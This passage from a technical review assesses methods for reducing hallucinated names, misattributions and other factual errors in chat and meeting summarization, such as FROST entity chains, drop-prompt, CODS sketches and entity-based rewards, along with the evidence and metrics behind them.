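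The first three rows are mostly about getting names and terms right. Porada and colleagues do not report a separate score for the spelling of people's names. The nearest measure is task assignment, which depends on both getting the name right and identifying the right person. "Bevan" is a misheard name for the right person, while giving Devon's task to his manager Marcus would be a misattribution. Both count as failures, so we can't tell from the improvement how much better the systems became at tracking who agreed to what.

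Gemini's jump from 6.9% to 63.0% is especially hard to interpret. Its score required an exact match with the name on record, whereas the OpenAI system received partial credit for part of a name. People in meetings seldom use each other's surnames, so a system with only the audio would often fail to produce an exact match even if it had correctly identified who was to do the work.

The researchers also tested parts of the extra material separately, using the OpenAI system on 50 meetings. With only notes on earlier meetings, it assigned 52.4% of tasks correctly. Voice samples raised this to 69.8%, written material to 75.2% and both together to 79.2%. The written material combined the staff list with emails, slides and agendas, so the effect of the names alone is unknown.

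Faithfulness improved less consistently, rising by 0.30 for the OpenAI system and falling slightly for Gemini. A language model assigned these scores and was instructed to ignore whether the summary credited statements to the right people. A summary that attributed all of Devon's remarks to Marcus could therefore receive full marks. The OpenAI system's gain may reflect more accurate numbers, product names and decisions, but it is not evidence of fewer misattributions.

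The judge also used a broader definition of faithfulness than the one used for SAMSum, accepting claims supported by either the meeting or a reference list of the organization's people and projects. If someone in a meeting mentions "Brindle" and the summary has "Brindlewood Commerce Group", the judge should treat the longer name as faithful. Ramprasad and colleagues counted a similar expansion, from "Biden" to "Joe Biden", as added world knowledge. The broader rule makes sense for a meeting assistant, because readers benefit from full names and can check them against the staff list. But a system would also lose no marks for taking a detail from the list's description of a project, even if nobody mentioned that detail in the meeting.

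Porada and colleagues attribute Gemini's lower score to the judge penalizing such expansions. This is possible, but the judge was explicitly told to accept them, and the researchers did not have people check those summaries. The extra material may instead have led Gemini to make more unsupported statements.

Lists of expected words can also cause errors. Both systems used a list of names and terms to correct their transcripts, and the Gemini model tended to change words that were already right until the researchers gave it stricter instructions. A third system, built from open-source speech software, started with a much worse transcript. When a language model edited that transcript using the list, it deleted about a quarter of the words in a sample of ten meetings, and the share of technical terms recovered fell from 36.4% to 30.2% across 27 meetings.

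## Does listing the summary's entities first reduce errors?

When a model writes an entity chain before the summary, the people it mentions match those in the human-written summary slightly better. There is little evidence that this planning alone prevents false statements. Deleting unsupported entities from the chain reduces invented names, but the human evaluations of this step covered only news articles. Deletion also can't correct a false claim about someone who is in the conversation.

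### How the model plans

Liu and Chen supply their summarizer with a list of names. Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summarizer to write its own list. Their method, FROST, covers dates, numbers and every kind of named entity, while Liu and Chen's lists contain only people. The training examples take four steps to prepare:

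1. A tagger finds the named entities in the reference summary, and pattern-matching rules find the dates and numbers.
2. Software joins them into a chain, in order of appearance, with a separator wherever a new sentence begins.
3. The chain goes in front of the reference summary. One marker shows where the chain starts and another where the summary starts.
4. The model trains to produce the whole sequence, chain and summary, from the source.

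For Hannah's chat, the chain would be Hannah, Betty, Amanda, a sentence break, and then Larry. The reference summary would follow it.

If d is the source, c the chain and s the summary, the probability of the whole output is

p(c, s | d) = p(c | d) × p(s | c, d).

A single decoder generates both the entity chain and the summary, one token at a time, and is trained with the same loss as in ordinary fine-tuning. FROST generates the names before any of the summary, whereas an ordinary model generates each name based partly on the words it has already written. Narayan and colleagues also hoped that access to the whole chain, including names not yet used, would help the model connect each entity with the right events, but their experiments do not test this directly.

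FROST is based on Pegasus, a model that learns to summarize by restoring important sentences removed from a document. FROST continues this pre-training on web pages and news, but with a chain of the missing sentences' entities in front of the text to be restored. Results were best after 1 million extra training steps, and continuing to 1.5 million didn't improve them.

A model could also plan one sentence at a time, writing a chain for the first sentence, then that sentence, then a chain for the second. In Hannah's case, it would not plan to mention Larry until it had written the first sentence. On news from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, planning the whole summary first gave better ROUGE scores and entities closer to those in the references.

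### Chains in the decoder and names in the input

FROST needs no list from outside, but a user can still edit its chain before the decoder continues.

To compare the two positions, Narayan and colleagues gave models oracle chains from the reference summaries of XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. ROUGE-2 was 36.5 with the chain in the decoder, 35.6 with it before the article in the input, and 34.6 with it after the article. On the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, the gap between the decoder and the better input position was only half a point. FROST, which had the chain in the decoder, was also the only one of these models with extra pre-training on chains, so the position may not explain the difference.

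An entity chain, like Liu and Chen's lists, does not specify what each person did. Later researchers tried plans made of questions and answers, which can include this information.

### Results on SAMSum

Narayan and colleagues included SAMSum among their four datasets. Its entity chains are mostly lists of names. The reference summaries in the validation set contain 2,594 named entities, 309 numbers and 33 dates.

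| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | Entity F1 | ROUGE-2 between chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus, fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 52.3 | 28.3 | 81.2 | 51.1 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned with chains | 52.4 | 27.7 | 83.6 | 55.3 |
| The same, with extra pre-training on chains | 51.9 | 27.7 | 83.6 | 55.2 |

Entity F1, which compares the entities in a summary with those in the reference, rose from 81.17 to 83.60. The last column shows how many word pairs the chain extracted from each finished summary shares with the reference's chain, so it also reflects order. This measure improved too, while the summaries' own ROUGE scores barely changed. The extra pre-training made no difference to entity F1.

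Planning therefore helped the model mention the right people in an order closer to the correct one. Narayan and colleagues say that entity F1 does not measure faithfulness. Like entity precision, it does not reflect who did what. The researchers did not evaluate the faithfulness of the SAMSum summaries.

### Deleting entities that are not in the source

Narayan and colleagues tested faithfulness on XSum, where about 69% of the test articles have a reference summary with at least one entity that doesn't occur in the article. A model trained on such references learns to put unsupported entities in its entity chains. They therefore state that planning alone does not ensure faithfulness.

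But a chain is easy to check. They used this in a procedure they call drop-prompt:

1. The model writes a chain and a summary as usual.
2. Software deletes any entity in the chain, or part of one, that does not occur in the source.
3. The decoder receives the shortened chain as if it had written that chain itself.
4. It writes a new summary from there.

One article reported that the English football club Walsall had signed a defender called Leahy from Falkirk. FROST generated the entity chain Walsall, Falkirk, Liam Leahy, two, followed by a summary in which "Liam Leahy" signed "a two-year deal". His first name is Luke in the reference summary. Neither "Liam" nor "two" was in the article, so the software deleted both from the chain. The new summary reads: "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer."

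The summary no longer contains the wrong first name, but it also omits the two-year contract length, which matched the reference. Instead, it adds a claim about the fee. "Free transfer" contains no name, date or number, so it never appears in a chain and the software can't delete it. Another version of FROST, also with drop-prompt, wrote that Leahy had moved "for an undisclosed fee", so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

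For the human evaluation, Narayan and colleagues drew 50 articles from an easier group, in which every entity in the reference summary occurs in the article, and 50 from a harder group, in which at least one does not. Three annotators rated the faithfulness of each summary from 1 to 5. The researchers also trained some models on a filtered version of XSum that contained only the easier examples.

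| Training data | Model | Entity precision, easier group | Human rating, easier group | Entity precision, harder group | Human rating, harder group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Pegasus, no chain | 0.800 | 4.20 | 0.361 | 3.15 |
| All | FROST | 0.751 | 4.13 | 0.357 | 3.31 |
| All | FROST with drop-prompt | 0.943 | 4.09 | 0.746 | 3.53 |
| Filtered | Pegasus, no chain | 0.887 | 4.39 | 0.501 | 3.37 |
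| Filtered | FROST | 0.806 | 4.19 | 0.491 | 3.55 |
| Filtered | FROST with drop-prompt | 0.943 | 4.41 | 0.826 | 3.85 |

Writing a chain did not reduce unsupported entities. FROST had lower entity precision than Pegasus in both groups, whichever data they trained on.

Drop-prompt greatly increased entity precision, but people did not always find the summaries more faithful. With all the training data, precision in the easier group rose from 0.751 to 0.943, while the human rating fell from 4.13 to 4.09. Narayan and colleagues nevertheless write that human ratings improved in every case. In the harder group, ratings did rise, from 3.31 to 3.53 with all the data and from 3.55 to 3.85 with filtered data.

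None of these changes from drop-prompt was statistically significant. In the easier group, no two models differed significantly. In the harder group, the best model combined filtered data with drop-prompt. It was significantly better than all the others except two: the same model without drop-prompt, and FROST with drop-prompt but unfiltered data. The combination was rated significantly higher than ordinary Pegasus (3.85 against 3.15), but the experiment was too small to show how much each part contributed.

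The decoder also doesn't have to follow the shortened chain. With all the training data, about a quarter of the entities in the harder group were still absent from the article after drop-prompt. Entity F1 fell from 52 to 34 in this group because the references contain unsupported entities. In the easier group it rose slightly, from 63.0 to 64.4.

A chain made entirely of entities from the source can still lead to a false statement. In one XSum article, Lord Browne, the former head of BP, warned oil companies about their costs. Narayan and colleagues edited the chain to show that FROST can summarize an article in different ways. When they supplied "Brent Crude" and "Unions", the model attributed the warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions". Liu and Chen's summaries centred on one person contained much the same kind of error.

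### Filtering the training data

Filtering can be done without a chain. It removes every training example whose reference has an entity that isn't in the source, so the model no longer learns to add such entities. For XSum, this left 62,700 of the 204,000 training examples. After filtering, ordinary Pegasus had higher entity precision and slightly higher human ratings, although the rating differences were not significant.

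Throwing away two thirds of the data can make summaries worse in other ways. Zhang, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving the Faithfulness of Abstractive Summarization via Entity Coverage Control* that filtering raised BART's entity precision on XSum from 54.1% to 70.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.8 to 42.2. Some of that drop is expected, since a model that stops inventing details will share fewer words with references that contain invented details.

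Their own method keeps all the examples and labels them instead. Software calculates the entity precision of each reference, sorts the examples into three groups of about equal size, and puts a code for low, medium or high precision in front of the source. When the model summarizes new text, the code is always "high". Entity precision on XSum reached 59.4%, with a ROUGE-1 of 43.8.

Expert annotators then checked 50 of the XSum summaries. The share judged faithful rose from 15% with ordinary BART to 28% with the codes. Extrinsic errors fell from 54% of summaries to 41%, but intrinsic errors hardly changed, going from 39% to 37%. One would expect this pattern from a signal based only on whether names occur in the source.

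Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that replaces each unsupported entity with one of the same type from the article. It made 27% of summaries faithful, but the share with intrinsic errors rose from 39% to 57%. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021), which introduced the method, explains that this can happen when the article contains no correct replacement. In a chat, replacing an invented John with the wrong participant would turn an obvious error into a less obvious misattribution.

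### Why matching names is unreliable in chats

On SAMSum, the codes raised BART's entity precision only from 78.5% to 80.2%, and ROUGE-2 stayed about the same. The human-written reference summaries scored just 71.2%, so by this measure they contained a higher proportion of invented entities than BART's summaries did.

The mismatches are almost certainly not all inventions. If they were, more than a quarter of the references would probably have an error, yet Wang's team found factual errors of any kind in only about 17% of those they checked. Many mismatches are probably differences in wording. A speaker may write "half 7" where the summary has "7:30", or use a nickname where the summary has the full name. The tagger can also make mistakes, especially in informal text.

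News summaries have a milder version of this problem. In *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023) had people examine entities that appeared in generated summaries but not in the article. The reviewers could infer 29% of these entities from the article, and the other 71% were hallucinations. Deleting every unmatched entity would therefore remove some correct information. In chats, the share of unmatched entities that are correct could be higher, and a filter that required exact matches would discard many sound training examples.

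### Deleting entities from a dialogue summary's plan

*PromptSum* contains the closest test of drop-prompt on conversations. Its model also writes an entity chain first, but the encoder then reads the chain together with the chat, and the model writes the summary in a second pass. During fine-tuning, the researchers kept the parameters of a pre-trained Pegasus model fixed and trained only two short sequences of vectors, one that makes the model write a chain and one that makes it write a summary.

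The deletion test used a model trained on only 100 SAMSum chats. For 67% of the test chats, the model's entity chain included at least one entity that was not in the chat. The researchers deleted those entities and had the model summarize these chats again.

| Measure | Original chain | Chain after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the summary's entities that are not in the chat | 22.2% | 14.0% |
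| Entity F1 with the reference | 55.9 | 47.0 |
| Average of three ROUGE scores | 29.7 | 27.7 |

Deletion removed more than a third of the unmatched entities, but the summaries then shared fewer entities with the references. That should rarely happen if all the deleted entities were invented, so the deletions probably included some times and names that were correct but written differently. The new summaries may also have dropped other correct entities.

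These numbers don't show whether the summaries became more faithful, because nobody read the SAMSum summaries to check. The human comparison covered only news, where four readers judged summaries of 50 articles from each of two datasets and found the model about as factually consistent as ordinary Pegasus.

The quality of the chains is another limit. Even after training on all 14,732 SAMSum chats, only 65% of the entities in the model's chains were in the reference's chain, and the model's chains included 62% of the reference's entities. The model also follows its chains quite closely, which helps when a chain is right but makes a mistaken one more harmful. When given the entities from the reference, the version trained on 100 chats mentioned all of them in 87% of cases.

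### Rewarding the right entities

Training can also use entities to score finished summaries. *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2025) does this for meeting transcripts, and a January 2026 video article, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Entity Hallucination Index for Text Summarization*, presents the method. In reinforcement learning, a model writes summaries, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce those with high rewards. Here the reward is the Entity Hallucination Index (EHI), which is higher for better summaries, despite its name.

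The training objective is the average reward, J = E[EHI(y, x)], over summaries y that the model writes for transcripts x. To increase it, the algorithm follows the gradient

∇J = E[EHI(y, x) × ∇ log p(y | x)].

Training therefore raises a summary's probability more when its reward is high. Katwe and colleagues also rescaled the rewards within each batch of examples, so that a summary's effect on training depends on how its reward compares with the others in the batch.

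They gave the formulas for the index's five components in a later paper, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*. Let I, R and G be the sets of entities in the source, the reference and the generated summary, and let n(·) be the number of entities in a set. Two components raise the index:

- EF = 3n(I∩R∩G) / (n(I) + n(R) + n(G)), for entities found in all three texts
- PH = 2n(R∩G) / (n(R) + n(G)), for entities that the summary shares with the reference

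The other three lower it:

- NH, the share of the summary's entities that are in neither the source nor the reference
- OF = 2n(I∩G) / (n(I) + n(G)), intended to penalize a focus on entities that the reference leaves out
- LF = (n(R) − n(I∩R) + n(I∩R∩G)) / (n(R) + n(G)), intended to penalize omissions

The index combines them as

EHI = (e^EF + e^PH) / (e^EF + e^PH + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF).

Hannah's chat shows what this reward can detect. Suppose the tagger finds all four names in both the chat and the reference. Four possible summaries would then score as follows:

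| Summary | EHI |
|---|---|
| Names all four people and gets everything right | 0.503 |
| Names all four people but has Amanda texting Larry at the park | 0.503 |
| Leaves out Larry | 0.486 |
| Replaces Larry with John | 0.466 |

The index penalizes an invented person and, to a lesser extent, an omission. It does not penalize misattributions, wrong verbs, wrong pronouns or added claims such as "free transfer". Katwe and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that the index covers only entities and that relations between them need a separate measure.

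The reward can even be higher for an incorrect summary if the reference contains the same error. If the reference mistakenly named John instead of Larry, a summary that repeated "John" would score 0.504, and one that correctly named Larry would score 0.441. The paper calls the index "reference-free", but these formulas require a reference.

Some of the reported scores are also inconsistent with the printed formula. Katwe and colleagues state that the index equals 1 when all three penalties are zero. But e⁰ is 1, not 0, so the penalties always add at least 3 to the denominator, and the index can't exceed about 0.64. It can't fall below about 0.20, because no component is greater than 1. Yet the 2025 paper reports scores of 0.0 and 0.12 before training. The 0.0 may be a default for summaries without entities, but the 0.12 belongs to a summary that names IBM and Oracle, so the experiments may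 have used a different formula.

### Results on meetings

Katwe and colleagues trained Flan-T5-Large, which can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so they split each transcript into overlapping pieces and summarized each one separately. They report that the index ranged from 0.0 to about 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. Entity F1 was mostly below 0.5 before training and frequently between 0.6 and 1.0 afterwards. They give no averages and no human ratings of faithfulness. Because the model was trained on the index, a higher index mainly shows that the training worked as intended, not that the summaries had fewer errors.

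The choice of meetings makes the result even harder to interpret. Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* that the publishers of this collection replaced the names of people, organizations, projects and places with numbered placeholders, such as "PERSON14", to protect participants' privacy. A tagger trained on ordinary text may not recognize "PERSON14" as a person, in which case the reward can't detect even an invented participant.

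The team entered four small models in a competition organized by Shinde and colleagues, who scored the results with GPT-4. On project meetings, the team's best model scored 1.08 out of 5 for covering the main topics, compared with 3.67 for summaries GPT-4 wrote from a simple instruction. The model's summaries averaged 36 words, while the human-written minutes averaged 429. It scored higher, at 2.96, on European Parliament sessions, whose transcripts are much shorter.

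These scores are weak evidence about the reward itself, because the organizers did not test the same models without it and none of their four criteria was faithfulness. They also had no money for human evaluation, and GPT-4's coverage scores correlated at only 0.17 with human ratings from an earlier competition. The results do suggest that a model can score well on an entity index while leaving out most of a meeting.

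The reward can also be based on whether each entity is judged factual, rather than on matching names. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a classifier that labels the entities in the training summaries as factual or non-factual. During reinforcement learning, the model receives a negative reward for the non-factual ones. If the classifier is accurate, this could avoid penalising correct entities that don't appear in the source.

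Katwe and colleagues (2026) compared the entity index with human ratings of news summaries. Its correlation with factual consistency was 0.15 across the average scores of 16 systems and 0.06 across individual summaries. They also tested an index that compares subjects, verbs and objects and so, unlike the entity index, distinguishes "Larry called Betty" from "Betty called Larry". Its correlation with consistency across the 16 systems was 0.51.

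## Does drafting a sketch before the summary reduce errors?

There is no good evidence that drafting a sketch first reduces errors in chat summaries, though it might prevent some that a list of names can't, because a sketch can include what people did as well as who they were. CODS, the main system that writes a sketch first, got most of its ROUGE improvement from a separate component that divides the chat into segments. In later evaluations, its summaries were no more faithful than BART's, and in one they were much less faithful.

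### How CODS builds a sketch

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Abstractive Dialogue Summarization with Sketch Supervision*, trained BART to write a turn-by-turn sketch and then the summary. As in FROST, a single decoder writes both. Software prepares the training sketches in four steps:

1. It merges consecutive messages from the same person and numbers the resulting turns.
2. Hand-written rules give each turn an intent label by looking for common words and patterns. A turn that starts with "are you" or "will you", for example, gets the label "confirm". The other labels are "why", "what", "where", "when" and "abstain", which covers everything else.
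3. A parser breaks each turn into phrases, and the software keeps those that share meaningful words with the reference summary.
4. The turn numbers, labels and phrases go into one string, followed by the marker "TL;DR" and the reference summary.

The training sketches are therefore oracle plans, and in real use the model has to predict which phrases matter.

Matching words can miss a decision that the reference phrases differently. In Hannah's chat, "Ask Larry" would stay in the sketch because the reference mentions Larry. But "Just text him", where Amanda tells Hannah to text Larry herself, would drop out because it shares no meaningful word with the reference's "She needs to contact Larry".

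The labels have gaps too. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Morgan invites Suzanne to a concert and she gladly accepts. The invitation gets the label "confirm", but her answer gets "why" and no phrase, so the sketch doesn't record that she accepted.

### One sentence per segment

The second component controls the length of the summary. To create training data, software takes the reference's sentences in order and matches each to a stretch of turns. The stretch for sentence m starts where the previous one ended, and its last turn is

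tₘ = the t that maximizes ROUGE-1(turns up to t, sentence m).

A classifier then learns to predict these cuts from the chat alone. It splits the chat wherever the predicted probability of a cut is above 0.5. A user who wants K sentences can instead take the K − 1 most probable cuts.

For each segment, the model reads the whole chat with markers around that segment, then writes a sketch and one summary sentence. Software then joins the sentences. Because the model writes each sentence separately, a pronoun may have nothing to refer to. CODS summarized Hannah's chat as "Amanda can't find Betty's number. Amanda suggests to text him." The summary doesn't mention Larry, so a reader can't tell who "him" is.

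Writing from a small group of turns may still improve accuracy. In *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (2020), Krishna, Khosla and colleagues selected the important turns for each section of a medical note, grouped related ones and generated one sentence per group. Experts judged these sentences significantly more factual than those of a purely abstractive system. The method used no sketch and, unlike CODS, discarded unimportant turns first.

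### From chat to sketch to summary

One SAMSum chat shows the whole process. Kelly hasn't received the rent that John says he sent, and it turns out that he got the last digit of her account number wrong. These are the turns for which CODS wrote a label or phrase:

| Turn | What happens | Label | Phrase in the sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kelly is missing the rent and asks if John checked with his bank | confirm | "haven't received the rent money", "check with your bank" |
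| 3 | Kelly asks him to check the account he sent it to | confirm | "check that you sent it to the right account" |
| 6 | John finds that the money left his account | abstain | "the money did go out of my account last week" |
| 7 | Kelly asks which account number he used | abstain | "did you send it to" |
| 9 | Kelly realizes that the number is wrong | what | "sent it to someone else's account" |
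| 11 | Kelly still needs the rent | abstain | "need the rent money though" |
| 12 | John will ask the bank to send it again | abstain | "i'll have to go to the bank tomorrow", and the rest of his plan |

For the other six turns, the sketch contains only "none". The summary begins, "John sent the rent money to the wrong account last week." It then describes his plan to visit the bank the next day and ask "if he can re-send the money", this time to Kelly.

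The sketch has more information than the list "Kelly, John" because it includes the verbs, the order of events and the negation in "haven't received". But it doesn't name the speakers, and its phrases can lose their subjects. For example, Kelly's "You sent it to someone else's account" becomes "sent it to someone else's account". Because this phrase is in Kelly's turn, a model with only the sketch could easily identify Kelly as the person who sent the money. CODS can avoid this mistake because it also uses the chat.

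Turn numbers help a little in two-person chats. The software merges consecutive messages from the same person, so the odd-numbered turns all belong to whoever spoke first. In a group chat, the number doesn't identify the speaker.

Two of the labels look wrong. Turn 7 asks a "what" question but is labeled "abstain", while turn 9, a statement, is labeled "what". The summary was still good, so the labels may matter less than the phrases, although Wu and colleagues did not test the two separately.

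The CODS paper calls its model's summary near-perfect and criticizes BART's for including the account number. But BART's summary is accurate, including where it says that John will ask if "they", the bank, can send the money again. The CODS summary has "he" instead of "they", even though the sketch had the right pronoun.

### Which component raised ROUGE?

Wu and colleagues tested each component alone, starting from a BART model already fine-tuned on XSum news summaries.

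| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 51.74 | 26.46 | 48.72 |
| BART with sketch | 51.79 | 26.85 | 49.15 |
| BART with segment control | 52.84 | 27.35 | 50.29 |
| CODS (both) | 52.65 | 27.84 | 50.79 |

The sketch raised ROUGE-L by 0.43 points on its own and by 0.50 when added to segment control. Segment control raised it by about 1.6 points with or without the sketch, so it accounts for roughly three quarters of the combined gain.

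Even the full gain may depend on the baseline. A plain BART model that Gao and Wan trained for their comparison of metrics scored 28.4 on ROUGE-2 and 50.2 on ROUGE-L, about the same as CODS. These scores also don't measure faithfulness.

### Human ratings

For the human evaluation, Wu and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each summary for 49 of the test chats (about 6%). The workers scored factual consistency as −1 for a serious error, 0 for minor errors and 1 if everything was correct. They rated informativeness on the same scale.

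| Summary | Consistency | Informativeness | Length relative to the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| CODS | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Human reference | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| BART, one sentence | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| CODS, one sentence | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Longest turn, copied | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The consistency gain of 0.04 is tiny, equivalent to about two summaries moving up one step over 49 chats. The scores for copied turns suggest that the ratings are noisy. They averaged only 0.70, although copying a turn word for word can't introduce a false statement, except perhaps by taking it out of context.

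Even if the gain is real, the ratings can't show that the sketch caused it. Raters saw summaries from BART and the full CODS system, but not from the versions with only the sketch or only segment control. CODS's summaries were also slightly shorter, which left less room for errors.

When each model wrote a one-sentence summary, CODS was far more informative than BART but no more consistent. The comparison is a good argument for using CODS to control length. BART's only length control was a token at the start of the summary that gave the number of sentences.

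Wu and colleagues also discarded ratings from workers who had given the human reference a −1, assuming those workers weren't paying attention. Some of them may have been right, since SAMSum references contain factual errors. The filter also raises the references' score.

Gao and Wan's evaluation is another reason for caution. They first had crowd workers rate their summaries for consistency, who gave human references 3.30 out of 5 and an early neural network 3.25. They rejected those ratings and recruited students, who gave the same two sources 4.37 and 1.57. The students rated BART 3.67 and CODS 3.64, so the small advantage Wu and colleagues found did not reappear.

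In the largest count, by Gao and colleagues in 2023, CODS had an error rate of 44.4% on 500 SAMSum chats, against 26.0% for BART. That gap is very unlikely to be chance, and it is strong evidence against the idea that CODS makes fewer errors. But it doesn't show that the sketch does harm, because segment control or the earlier fine-tuning on XSum, whose references often include unsupported details, could be responsible.

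### A reading of 100 summaries

Wu and colleagues also compared 100 CODS summaries with the reference summaries. They looked at three known difficulties: connecting names with actions, finding the outcome of a discussion, and choosing what is important. They conclude that CODS does well on the first two and partly credit the "clear logic" of the sketch, but they give no counts, and some of their examples are less convincing than they suggest.

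One supposed success concerns Ann, whose father is turning 50. In the reference summary, Ann doesn't know what to give him, and Fiona suggests a paintball match. CODS generated "Ann and Fiona are planning a surprise birthday party for her dad." It names both people correctly and identifies the father as Ann's, but if the reference is correct, the party and the joint plan are errors.

In the reference summary for one example of missing information, Rachel's aunt is in hospital after an accident. CODS wrote that Rachel "is at the hospital with her aunt", which the reference doesn't support. It also wrote "She will give her a hug", where either pronoun could refer to either woman.

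In the example about a discussion's outcome, Paul asks Cindy what colour flowers to buy, and they settle on red roses after she rejects yellow and pink. CODS and BART both got this right, so the example doesn't distinguish them.

CODS did better than BART on a chat about holidays, in which Mike considers Egypt, Celia suggests Croatia, and Mike likes the idea. BART wrote that they "will go" to Croatia, while CODS correctly wrote only that Mike liked the idea. On a chat about lost sunglasses, both models wrongly attributed the sunglasses to Adrian. The one-sentence CODS summary also placed them in "Phil's car", although Phil had called the car Deana's.

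### When a phrase misleads

A phrase taken out of its dialogue turn can lose the words that determine its meaning. Xu, Karim and colleagues (2024) saw this happen in *Salient Information Prompting to Steer Content in Prompt-based Abstractive Summarization*. They trained a small model to find phrases in a conversation that a reference summary would probably include, then put those phrases in language models' prompts with a request to consider using them.

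In one chat, Jake tells his friends that they have no English class today because the teacher, Smith, is ill and the school couldn't find a replacement. Mistral-7B, a small open model, summarized this correctly without key phrases. When given key phrases that included "Jake", "replacement" and "english today" but not the negation, it wrote, "Vanessa is excited that Jake is teaching English today instead of Smith".

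In another chat, Sam asks to buy earphones for £180 instead of £187, and the seller, Lia, refuses. The phrases included "£180", and in Mistral's new summary Lia offers Sam that price. Every name and number in the sentence comes from the chat, so a check for unsupported entities would miss the error.

Xu and colleagues measured faithfulness with AlignScore, an automatic metric, on 500 test conversations from each dataset:

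| Model | SAMSum, no phrases | SAMSum, with phrases | City council meetings, no phrases | City council meetings, with phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant | 85.8 | 88.0 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.9 | 84.7 | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Falcon-40B | 81.6 | 81.6 | not tested | not tested |

The effect on faithfulness therefore depended on the model, while coverage improved more clearly. People checking Claude Instant's summaries of 50 SAMSum chats found 63.3% of the expected facts, up from 53.6%. Adjusted for length, the share rose only from 38.4% to 40.7%.

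An earlier method, described in *Language Model as an Annotator* (2021), uses DialoGPT, a language model trained on online conversations, to label keywords in the chat itself. BART then summarizes the labelled chat. The paper's human evaluation covered informativeness, conciseness and coverage, but not faithfulness. In a later evaluation by Gao and Wan, students rated a BART version of this method 3.72 for consistency, only slightly above plain BART's 3.67.

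### Plans for bookings

Plans have helped more in conversations with a predictable structure. *TODSum* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) summarizes conversations in which a customer books hotels, trains or restaurants through an agent. The plan is a dialogue state, a list of entries such as "price = cheap". If the customer asks for a three-star hotel but settles for four stars, the final state lists only four stars. A CODS sketch could include both requests without showing which one the customer settled on.

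Zhao and colleagues scored factuality by comparing the entries mentioned in each summary with the correct state. The score is an F1, so it penalizes omissions as well as errors.

| What BART receives or writes | Factuality | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the conversation | 55.5 | 55.7 |
| Receives a predicted state only | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| Receives the conversation and a predicted state | 61.2 | 57.8 |
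| Receives the conversation and the correct state | 66.2 | 60.7 |
| Receives the conversation, writes the state and then the summary | 43.2 | 49.6 |

Supplying a predicted state also raised precision, which does not penalize omissions, from 56.7 to 61.7. In ratings of 100 summaries, the average factualness score rose from 3.57 to 4.12 out of 5, close to the reference summaries' 4.26. This is fairly strong evidence that a plan can reduce errors even when it does not come from the reference summary.

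But the last row is the closest equivalent to CODS, and it had the lowest factuality score. The separate program predicted the states more accurately than BART did when it wrote them itself. Zhao and colleagues describe their joint model as simple and weak, so a better joint model might do well.

As Zhao and colleagues made the states in the plan less accurate by randomly deleting, changing or adding entries, the summaries became less factual. Faulty states did more harm when the model was summarizing than during training.

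The results may not carry over to chats between friends. The reference summaries in this collection began as text generated from the customers' booking goals, so a state contains most of the information a summary should include. BART scored higher on factuality when given only the state than when given only the conversation. Hannah's chat has no comparable list of entries.

A plan can also help during training even if the model doesn't generate it before the summary. In *Few-Shot Dialogue Summarization via Skeleton-Assisted Prompt Transfer*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same booking conversations but only 100 training summaries. Their plan was a skeleton, made up of the turns whose removal most changes the predicted dialogue state. During part of the training, BART generated the skeleton after its main output. The final stage left out the skeleton, so the finished model generates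 only a summary.

Crowd workers' average faithfulness rating rose from 1.70 to 1.82 out of 2, compared with 1.90 for the reference summaries. Putting the skeleton first lowered ROUGE-1 by between 0.2 and 4.1 points in all three versions of the method. The benefit must therefore come from training on skeletons, or from the additional training itself, and not from writing a skeleton before each summary.

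### Writing out the facts first

A plan made of complete statements avoids some of the problems with phrases. Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, had GPT-4o extract facts from a meeting, each with enough context to make sense on its own. The model then checked the facts against the transcript, selected the relevant ones, arranged them in an outline and wrote a summary from them. After a final review, the summary could be revised.

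Compared with asking GPT-4o for a summary directly, the median hallucination score fell from 3 to 1 on 50 meetings from QMSum and from 4 to 1 on 50 artificial meetings from FAME. The scale goes up to 5, and lower is better. The median score for coreference errors, which confuse who is being referred to, was already 0, so there was little room for improvement.

Extracting and rating the facts in separate steps seemed to matter. When Kirstein and colleagues had the model do both at once, the hallucination score rose to 5. Removing the check against the transcript made no measurable difference, perhaps because only 8 of 150 facts had needed correction.

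GPT-4o both wrote and scored the summaries, and people did not check these results. It may have given higher scores to summaries that read like lists of well-supported facts, and it could have missed statements credited to the wrong person.

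## What helps a model keep track of who did what?

Two kinds of method have reduced misattributions in human evaluations of summaries of about 100 chats. Liu, Shi and Chen linked each pronoun to the person it refers to, and Tang's team trained models to tell correct summaries from corrupted ones. The evidence for linking pronouns is mixed, because a later study found more errors in summaries from a model with coreference information than in those from plain BART.

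### Why a list of names is not enough

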